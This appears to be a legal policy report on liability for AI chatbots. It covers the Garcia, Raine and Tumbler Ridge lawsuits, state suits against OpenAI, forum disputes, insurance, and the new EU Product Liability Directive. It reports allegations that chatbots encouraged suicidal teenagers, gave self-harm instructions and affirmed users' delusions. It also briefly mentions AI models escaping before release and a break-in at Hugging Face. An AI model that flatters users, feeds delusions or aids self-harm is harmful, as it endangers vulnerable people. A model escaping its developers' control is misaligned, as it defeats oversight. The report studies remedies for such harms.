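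Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. It cited failed lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons and Dragons. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said the court was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Legal Newsline reported, but let most of the case proceed.

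Commentators disagree about whether Conway also decided that the chatbot was a product, which matters because strict liability generally applies to products and not to services. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* says Conway did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The opinion gives some support to both readings. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. The ruling was also preliminary, so the evidence could have changed the answer.

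Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong. They are right that the judge said little about why words from a machine should be treated differently from words in a book, which readers also have a right to receive. A higher court might have said more, but defendants usually can't appeal this kind of ruling immediately.

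In January 2026 the defendants settled with Garcia and with families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). The settlements may have compensated the families well, but they set no binding precedent and did not show other developers how much an unsafe design could cost them.

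### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and given him instructions. To support the product liability claim, they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If they can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that a safer design wasn't feasible.

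OpenAI answered that Raine had misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms, which prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. It also disputed that ChatGPT had caused his death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company claimed Raine had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11 and had asked people for help without success.

The misuse defence looks weak because a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some teenagers in distress will confide in its chatbot. Causation is a more serious obstacle. A jury would have to judge how likely the death would have been without ChatGPT, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another person's suicide.

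In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped Raine with 11 other cases and put all 12 on hold until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order set no trial date. Federal cases are proceeding separately. In April, a federal judge refused to pause another wrongful-death suit, partly because claims about suicide and claims about violence against others could end differently, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

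### Section 230 and the question of what ChatGPT is

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. It applies poorly to chatbots because the company's own model writes the answers. Plaintiffs also try to avoid both Section 230 and the First Amendment by suing over a product's design instead of its content.

That strategy has worked once against social media companies. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, reasoning that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content, as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports. Meta expects to win on appeal. Separating design from content will also be harder with a chatbot, since its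 alleged defects, such as flattering users or agreeing with their delusions, consist largely of what it writes.

OpenAI is testing all these defences in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped the gunman. It has argued in a motion to dismiss that ChatGPT is not a product, defective or otherwise, and that chatbots aren't liable for criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned. A victim's widow has replied that free speech does not shield the company (Capriel (2026), *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs have since amended several of the suits, and OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too. European legislation already classes software as a product for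 strict liability.

### Nine states sue OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging an unsafe product and a failure to warn. On 14 October eight more attorneys general each sued in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026).

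All nine cases are at an early stage, but they may avoid the difficulty in Raine of proving what caused a particular death. Under many consumer-protection laws, a state can seek penalties for a misleading safety claim without that proof. States also have less reason than a grieving family to accept a confidential settlement. But a case about advertising may lead a company only to advertise more carefully, without making its chatbot safer.

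### A technical standard as evidence of care

In a negligence case, a technical standard can help the jury decide what a reasonable developer would have done. A plaintiff can show that the developer ignored a test the standard recommends, and the developer can show that it followed the standard, but neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

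Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a statute can itself establish carelessness if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Four of the eight cases in the original request for coordination use this theory, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

A standard can therefore gain legal force in a country whose legislature never adopted it. A lawyer in San Francisco could show the jury a European standard to prove that a precaution was known and practical. But ISO/IEC 42001 would be of limited use to either side because it has no rules on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. A company's own rules may reveal more. In its lawsuit over a school shooting, British Columbia says that OpenAI's human reviewers advised telling the police about the shooter, but that the company didn't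 do so.

### Which safety features changed

Character.AI published suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, and OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day of the Raine complaint. According to *Characterai google teen suicide settlement* (2026), Character.AI later gave users under 18 a separate model with stricter limits, added parental controls and finally banned minors from open-ended chats.

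OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to restrict what minors see, and it extended this to the EU later. These changes reached well beyond the United States, as the Brussels effect would predict for a feature that is easier to build once for all markets. But warnings to parents reach only those who have linked their account to their child's.

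Thubron attributes some of OpenAI's changes to the Raine lawsuit. The dates fit, but OpenAI published some of the safeguards the day the complaint arrived, so it must have planned at least those beforehand. Other pressures were growing. The Federal Trade Commission began questioning chatbot companies in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots a month later. Bad publicity could have had the same effect as the threat of damages.

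OpenAI's rules on contacting the police show the difficulty more clearly. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June without telling the police. It says it has since changed its rules and would now report such an account. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the Canadian government demanded safety changes in February. The first civil suit came in March, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). OpenAI may have changed its rules because it expected to be sued, but the government's demand explains the change at least as well. Internal records showing why managers approved a change would be better evidence than its date.

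### Victims abroad in a Californian court

People harmed abroad can sue in California, and several have. Families from Tumbler Ridge sued OpenAI and Altman there in April 2026. The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reports that one victim had first sued in Canada but dropped that case. British Columbia's government also sued in September. A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide, and in October the parents of a Chinese national with epilepsy sued over a schedule for reducing her medication that they say ChatGPT designed (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

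The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, also sued OpenAI in October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes their allegation that ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas about death over three months. They say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities. They want damages, and they want children's access limited until ChatGPT is independently verified to be safe. A court order limiting access could protect children in many countries.

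#### Sending a case back to the victim's country

Under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, an American judge can dismiss a lawsuit that a foreign court could handle more suitably. The judge first asks whether the foreign court is available and adequate, then considers where the witnesses and evidence are and how strong each country's interest in the dispute is. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less deference than a local plaintiff's. It also held that the foreign law being less favorable to the plaintiff should normally carry little weight in the decision.

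OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases moved to Canada and has filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It says the police officers, school officials and mental-health providers are in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). British Columbia answers that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). Its attorney general also argues that "the decision not to report happened in California" (quoted in The Standard, *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*, 2026).

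Each side is right about where some of the evidence is. California is the better place to find out why OpenAI stayed silent. But to show that a warning would have prevented the shooting, the plaintiffs need evidence of what Canadian police would have done in the eight months after the ban, and much of that evidence is in British Columbia.

The families have a financial reason to prefer California, since a Canadian court would probably award much less. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* quotes one of their lawyers as saying that a Canadian court can't deter "a company of this size". The federal judge had not publicly ruled on the question by 5 December. On 3 December, the judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, with limited redactions, over OpenAI's objections, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler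 Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

British Columbia's support for the families does not guarantee that the cases will stay in American courts. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, the Indian government sued the American company Union Carbide in New York and argued that Indian courts couldn't handle the case. American courts sent it to India anyway, and in 1989 the company settled claims over thousands of deaths for $470 million, far less than India had sought.

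The Habib family and several others sued in state court, where a Californian precedent could weaken their cases. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), Norwegian and Swedish families sued over heart valves made in California. The state's highest court allowed the cases to be suspended so that Scandinavian courts could hear them, partly because lawsuits by Californians would already deter the manufacturer.

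This reasoning is weak for ChatGPT. It had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, 67.7 million of them in the United States, according to the petition in the coordinated cases. If harm is spread evenly among users, lawsuits by Americans would make OpenAI pay for about a tenth of it. That may justify a cheap fix for everyone, but not an expensive one.

A dismissal would not necessarily end the dispute. Before dismissing a case, judges often require the defendant to accept the foreign court's authority, and California generally enforces foreign money judgments. Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) describes a Canadian copyright case in which OpenAI made the opposite argument, that the United States was clearly the better forum, and Ontario's appeal court disagreed. A family in Lebanon may find it harder to collect than one in Canada, because OpenAI is less likely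 to have assets in Lebanon.

### What insurers ask for

Liability can also influence developers through their insurers. An insurer that expects to pay claims has reason to demand testing, human review or a plan for incidents, and to charge careless companies more. American fire insurers did this for electrical goods by backing Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing such goods in the 1890s and whose mark many buyers still look for.

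Some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from certain policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If a small company's policy contains such an exclusion and its chatbot injures someone, the victim may win a judgment that the company cannot pay. The insurer also no longer has a financial reason to check the product.

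A few insurers do offer coverage for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in San Francisco, launched in 2025 with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits against it and insurance for companies that pass. In the PIP case, the certifier at first lost nothing by overlooking a problem. This arrangement corrects that fault, because an insurer that relies on a lax audit has to pay the claims.

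However, insurers only care about harm up to the policy limit. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source said it was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of the $100 billion catastrophe in the earlier example. Insurers also have few past AI losses to base prices on, and a policy can exclude harm abroad, as PIP's did for women outside France.

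### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Shavell doubts that product liability does much good even when companies can pay. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), he and Mitchell Polinsky argued that manufacturers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set rules. Many victims also have insurance. Polinsky and Shavell estimated that for each dollar a victim receives, the parties and the courts spend about another dollar on the legal process. They also found little evidence that liability had made cars, small aircraft or vaccines safer. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), says that strict liability for AI could discourage systems that do more good than harm.

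John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied to Polinsky and Shavell the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that Polinsky and Shavell had too much faith in markets and regulators, and that a few studies finding no effect don't show that liability fails to deter. They also objected to judging the law only by its costs and benefits, because the law gives an injured person the right to hold the manufacturer to account.

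For chatbots, Goldberg and Zipursky currently have the better case. Parents can't easily tell how a chatbot will treat a child in distress, and no American regulator approves it before sale. Market pressure does even less for the people killed in Tumbler Ridge, whose safety didn't depend on whether they had chosen ChatGPT. Lawsuits can also reveal evidence that customers and regulators couldn't see, such as the conversations the judge has just ordered released. But Polinsky and Shavell's objection to the cost of lawsuits still stands, especially for a family in Lebanon that may spend years arguing about where to sue before a court considers whether the chatbot was defective.

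## Europe's product liability law for software and AI

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product, but EU legislation already treats software as one. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person harmed by defective software, including an AI system, can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that go on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so both sets of rules will be in use for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

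The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024) covers software whether customers download it or use it over the internet. Its preamble also treats an AI system's provider as the manufacturer. But it excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a developer may argue that a chatbot's replies are information too. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a claim over harmful advice under the old directive. A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

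A chatbot is different because the software composes each reply as it runs. The preamble counts software as a product partly because it can cause damage "through its execution". A single wrong fact in a reply resembles the error in the horseradish column, but a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions for months looks more like a case of faulty design.

### What makes software defective

The claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including foreseeable misuse by children. A manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect or by excluding liability in its contract with the user. OpenAI's argument in the Raine case, that the boy had broken its terms of use,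 would therefore be weaker in Europe, although a court can reduce the damages if the victim was partly at fault.

Software also changes after sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence for software under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer is therefore responsible for releasing a harmful update and for failing to supply one needed for safety. If it learns in March 2027 that long conversations weaken its chatbot's safeguards but doesn't release a fix until September, a user harmed in June can base a claim on the missing update. The developer also remains liable if it designed a system that could learn after sale and the system learned something dangerous.

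Manufacturers keep a "development risk" defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. For software, that time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers may therefore lose the defence once researchers publish a paper describing the flaw, even if they do so a year after launch.

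### Evidence from the company's files

A user can save conversations with a chatbot, but only the company has its test results and other users' complaints. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the company to compile new documents from its data, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Such disclosure is routine in American lawsuits but much less so in continental Europe. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) calls the disclosure rule a first for German product liability law.

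If the company doesn't comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This sanction works well across borders because an Irish judge can't send officers into a data centre in California, but can still apply the presumption.

The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.

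A further presumption helps claimants when technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove. They then need to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example and adds that claimants need not explain how an AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, the claimant must still show that a defect is likely. A survey that Mondaq published in June 2026 therefore overstates the change in saying that makers of complex products will have to prove the products' safety in court without the claimant first proving a defect. The directive doesn't define "excessive difficulties", so judges in different countries may apply different standards.

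### How a breach of the AI Act helps a claimant

The presumption based on broken safety rules connects liability to the AI Act. The preamble gives the example of a product that fails to record information about its operation when the law requires it to, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep such logs. If diagnostic software kept no logs and gave a wrong result that injured a patient, the patient could ask the court to presume a defect. The hospital's supplier would then have to prove that the software was safe, with no logs to use as evidence.

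This will take time to matter, because lawmakers have delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028. Most chatbots aren't high-risk systems, but a chatbot user could instead point to the AI Act's ban on AI that exploits a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and seems intended to prevent this kind of injury. The duty to report serious incidents is less promising, because a company can break it only after the incident. No court has yet decided which of the Act's duties count as product safety requirements.

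Public enforcement could make private claims easier. If the European Commission found that a developer had failed to assess its model's risks, claimants could use the decision without repeating the investigation.

Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that regulatory approval and compliance are relevant to whether a product is defective but don't by themselves rule out a defect. A company that follows a weak European standard can therefore have the presumption of conformity under the AI Act and still lose in court. Liability can make up for some weaknesses in standards, but only after someone has been hurt.

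### What the law leaves out

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, not companies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the directive abolishes financial caps on liability and the €500 threshold for property claims.

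The directive doesn't cover discrimination, privacy violations or purely financial losses. A woman rejected by biased hiring software can't sue its maker under the directive, though she may have a claim under equality law. Hugging Face couldn't use the directive to sue OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in either, because only individuals can claim, not companies. If an escaped model destroyed a person's files, that person's claim might still fail, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service.

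Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt AI model into a product it sells, that company is liable for the model's defects. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, so a free chatbot isn't automatically exempt.

Claimants have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and an AI system's own learning can count as one. A chatbot released in 2025 could come under the new law after a major upgrade in 2027.

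### A chatbot user in Ireland

A woman in Cork talks every day to a chatbot that an American company supplies through its website. The company launched the chatbot in 2027, after the new rules took effect. Over several months it agrees with her growing belief that her neighbours are spying on her, and she has a psychotic episode.

She needs a medical certificate, because ordinary distress doesn't count. Irish law recognises psychiatric injury, but Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* says compensation for psychological harm alone has traditionally been limited. With the certificate and her saved conversations, she could ask the court to order disclosure of the company's tests on delusional users. If the tests showed the chatbot regularly encouraged delusions, she would have strong evidence of a defect. The company would probably argue that she was already ill, so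 causation would be the hardest part of her case, as it is in the American lawsuits.

The directive gives her several possible defendants so that someone in the EU can answer for a foreign product. Most of them exist only when a company ships goods:

| Possible defendant | Condition | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Always liable for a defect, wherever it is based | The American company |
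| Importer | Puts a foreign product on the EU market | Nobody, unless another company supplies the chatbot in the EU |
| Authorised representative | Has a written mandate from the manufacturer | Possibly the representative appointed under the AI Act |
| Fulfilment provider | Provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch | Nobody |
| Distributor | Fails to name a liable party in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month | Nobody, since she used the company's website |
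| Online platform | As for distributors, and only if it appears to be the seller or to control the seller | Nobody |

That leaves the manufacturer and perhaps its AI Act representative, whose main job is to deal with the authorities. The directive's definition looks broad enough to make the representative liable to victims as well, but this is untested. A representative could also be a small office with little money. A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament has passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to examine whether such representatives should have to carry liability insurance.

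The largest developers may be easier to sue than this invented company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both contracted with European users through Irish subsidiaries. A court could treat such a subsidiary as the importer of its parent's chatbot, and a judgment against the subsidiary would be enforceable throughout the EU.

### Which court and whose law

An Irish court would probably hear the case. The EU's Brussels I Regulation lets consumers sue at home if a company directs its business at their country, even if the company is based outside the EU. The company can't remove that right in its terms of use. It could object that the rule covers contract disputes, not personal injuries, but the Court of Justice has applied the rule to a non-contractual claim that was inseparable from a consumer's contract. If the objection succeeded, the woman could still use Irish rules that let a court authorise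 a lawsuit against a foreign defendant over a wrong committed in Ireland.

If she sued an Irish subsidiary, the court couldn't send the case to California on the ground that an American court would be more suitable. In *Owusu v Jackson* (2005), the Court of Justice ruled that courts may not do this when the defendant is based in their own country. The families from Tumbler Ridge don't have this protection in their case against OpenAI in California.

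The court would then choose the applicable law under another EU regulation, Rome II. In product cases, this is normally the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on sale there. A company can avoid this rule if it couldn't reasonably have foreseen sales in that country, which is hard to argue after accepting Irish subscribers. Writing Californian law into its terms wouldn't help the company either, because Rome II lets a consumer agree to a different law only after the harm has occurred.

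The same rule leaves out most people who live outside Europe. If a man in São Paulo used the same chatbot and sued the Irish subsidiary in Dublin, the court would have to hear the case, but it would normally apply Brazilian law, without the directive's presumptions.

### Collecting the money in the United States or China

A company with bank accounts or a subsidiary in the EU may pay the Irish judgment because it could lose those assets. If it has no assets there, the woman must ask a court in the company's own country to enforce the judgment.

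The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is supposed to make it easier to enforce one country's court judgments in another. It has been in force since September 2023, and its members include Ukraine, Uruguay, Britain and the EU apart from Denmark. The United States signed it in 2022 but hasn't ratified it, and China hasn't joined.

Even American ratification might not help in this case. The convention's rule on injuries covers death and physical injury, and it requires that the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. The woman's injury is psychological, and the company could argue that the act took place in California, where it designed the chatbot. She would need a different ground, for example that the company had defended itself in Dublin without objecting to the court's jurisdiction.

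For now, American state law determines whether a foreign award of money can be enforced in the United States. California and most other states have adopted a uniform law under which their courts generally enforce such awards. They must refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant, and they may refuse if the claim offends public policy. The defendant could argue that the judgment punishes speech protected by the First Amendment. A 2010 federal law stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. An award for a badly designed product is very different from a libel judgment, but American judges haven't settled to what extent a chatbot's words count as speech.

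Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, which means that the other country's courts would enforce a Chinese judgment. China has treaties with several EU members, including France, Italy and Spain, but not with Ireland. Its courts have become more willing to find reciprocity, and in 2022 the Shanghai Maritime Court enforced an English judgment on that basis in a dispute between shipping companies. A judgment against a leading AI developer could be more sensitive, and Chinese courts can refuse a judgment that they consider contrary to China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

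### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most will probably miss the deadline. Eversheds Sutherland's article, dated 3 November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The finished list omitted Germany, which had published its law on 27 October, and Latvia, whose parliament had passed one two days later, so at least four countries are ready. Sweden's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

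Matheson reports that Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. If Ireland misses it, the woman in Cork may be unable to use the new rules, because an individual can't rely directly on a directive against a private company. Irish judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and she might be able to claim damages from the Irish state for its delay.

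The directive forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, with a few exceptions. Some have copied it closely. Rijksoverheid's *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten* (2026) says that the Dutch bill adopts the rules one to one. Other texts already differ:

- Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive", so difficulty in proving a defect is enough for the presumption based on complexity.
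- Finland's draft doesn't allow the development risk defence. Germany and Sweden keep it, and Hungary limits it for medicines.
- Lithuania's draft covers psychological harm without requiring that it be "medically recognised".
- Latvia's law also covers some services, including those that can affect people's health, according to Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*.
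- Germany lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities.

The German addition could be valuable in AI cases, because the company that sells a chatbot often buys the model from another developer. But at a hearing described in Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that a national parliament had the power to add it. The directive's preamble supports the German parliament, since it lists third-party disclosure among the matters the directive doesn't regulate.

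### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who sue over carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. It could have helped people the product directive leaves out, such as the rejected job applicant, and would also have applied to businesses that use AI without making it.

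The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes a shift from liability towards the AI Act's rules, which companies must follow before any harm occurs. However, fines under the AI Act go to public funds and don't compensate the people harmed, as liability can.

The argument returned to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, when Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development, which would close the gap for models that escape before release. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That answer is less convincing because lawyers dispute whether the Act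 covers testing, and the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

### Britain's proposal

Britain still has a product liability law from 1987, based on the old European directive. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed extending it to software and AI systems. The Commission's *Product liability* lists many changes that resemble the EU's, including liability for authorised representatives, compensation for lost data and a presumption of defect in exceptionally difficult cases.

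The proposal explicitly goes further in one respect, because its definition of a product would include the design features of social media and other online platforms. Such features were the subject of the recent verdict against Meta and YouTube in California. But the consultation runs until 14 January 2027, the final report is due in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

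Under its post-Brexit arrangements, Northern Ireland must adopt the EU directive by the same deadline as member states. Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September. Once Northern Ireland adopts the directive, chatbot users in Belfast will have stronger rights than those in London.

### Harm too large or too widespread for a lawsuit

If a faulty update deletes family photographs from a million phones, few owners will sue on their own, because each loss is too small to justify a claim. EU countries must allow approved organisations to sue on behalf of groups of consumers, and Ireland has done so since April 2024. But Mondaq's *Navigating the Evolving Product Liability Landscape* points out that Ireland generally prohibits outsiders from funding lawsuits, so an organisation with the right to sue may not be able to afford it.

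After a catastrophe, claims can exceed everything the developer owns. The directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. Germany's consumer federation told the Bundestag hearing that, if such cases arise, industry should pay into a fund like the one that protects German holidaymakers when a tour operator goes bankrupt.

Nuclear power has a more developed liability system. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it did nothing wrong, and victims can't sue its suppliers. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. In return, countries may cap its liability. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims, and the other member countries must enforce their judgments. Such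 a system would solve most of the Cork woman's difficulties, since she would know whom to sue and where, and there would be money to pay her.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers whether AI needs something similar. Tran argues that AI harm will often cross borders, because companies in several countries build and run the same system, and that liability law confined to one country can't deal with it. Tran looks to nuclear power, vaccines, finance and environmental law for principles that might carry over to AI: strict liability, channelling claims to one party, and shared compensation funds. Tran deliberately does not propose a particular institution.

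The nuclear model fits AI badly in some respects. A nuclear plant has one licensed operator and a fixed site, whereas several companies may share responsibility for an AI system. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. If a treaty made the American developer solely liable, the firm could be careless without having to pay for the harm. If the treaty made the firm solely liable, it might not have the money to compensate victims, and the developer would have less reason to make the model safe. A rule could instead assign responsibility to whoever controls the system when the harm occurs, but if anyone can download the model, that may be an anonymous user.

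The caps on nuclear liability are another weakness. Since 2022 the Paris Convention has required operators to cover at least €700 million, and public money can raise the total to €1.5 billion. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen, roughly €60 billion. Japan had no cap, but its government had to provide most of the money at first. Tran doubts that the same public support would be justified for AI, because private AI products don't clearly provide public goods the way vaccines and energy do.

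A treaty also protects people only if the right countries join. The Soviet Union belonged to neither nuclear convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to farmers elsewhere in Europe whose produce was contaminated. An AI convention without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers, and Tran sees the two countries' rivalry as a serious obstacle to any agreement.

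The EU could adopt part of the nuclear model without either country's involvement by requiring foreign developers to carry insurance, or pay into a compensation fund, before they sell in Europe. The woman in Cork would then have someone able to pay her claim. The man in São Paulo would need Brazil to pass a similar law.

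## Professional licences for engineers and for those who use AI

If the woman in Cork wins her case, the American company pays, but the engineers who trained its chatbot keep their jobs and can build another. A professional licence lets a licensing board punish the person who made the decision.

### How a licence enforces a norm

A structural engineer in the United States typically earns an accredited degree, passes an exam on the fundamentals, works for about four years and passes a second exam in her field. The state then lets her stamp drawings with her seal, which a city requires before it will issue a permit for a large building. If the client wants thinner beams than she considers safe, she can refuse to seal the design, and the client has to find another licensed engineer who will take the risk. If she seals a dangerous design, the state board can revoke her licence, and she can no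 longer do this work for anyone in that state.

Licensing has these effects only if licensed engineers alone can approve a building. If unlicensed people could approve it too, the client could ignore an engineer's refusal, and losing her licence would do her much less harm.

### The software exam that few people took

In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. Experienced engineers could at first qualify without an exam. Texas closed that route in 2006, before a software exam existed, so for seven years candidates had to pass an exam in another discipline, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). NSPE, the Texas board and two engineering bodies developed a national software exam, which was first offered in 2013.

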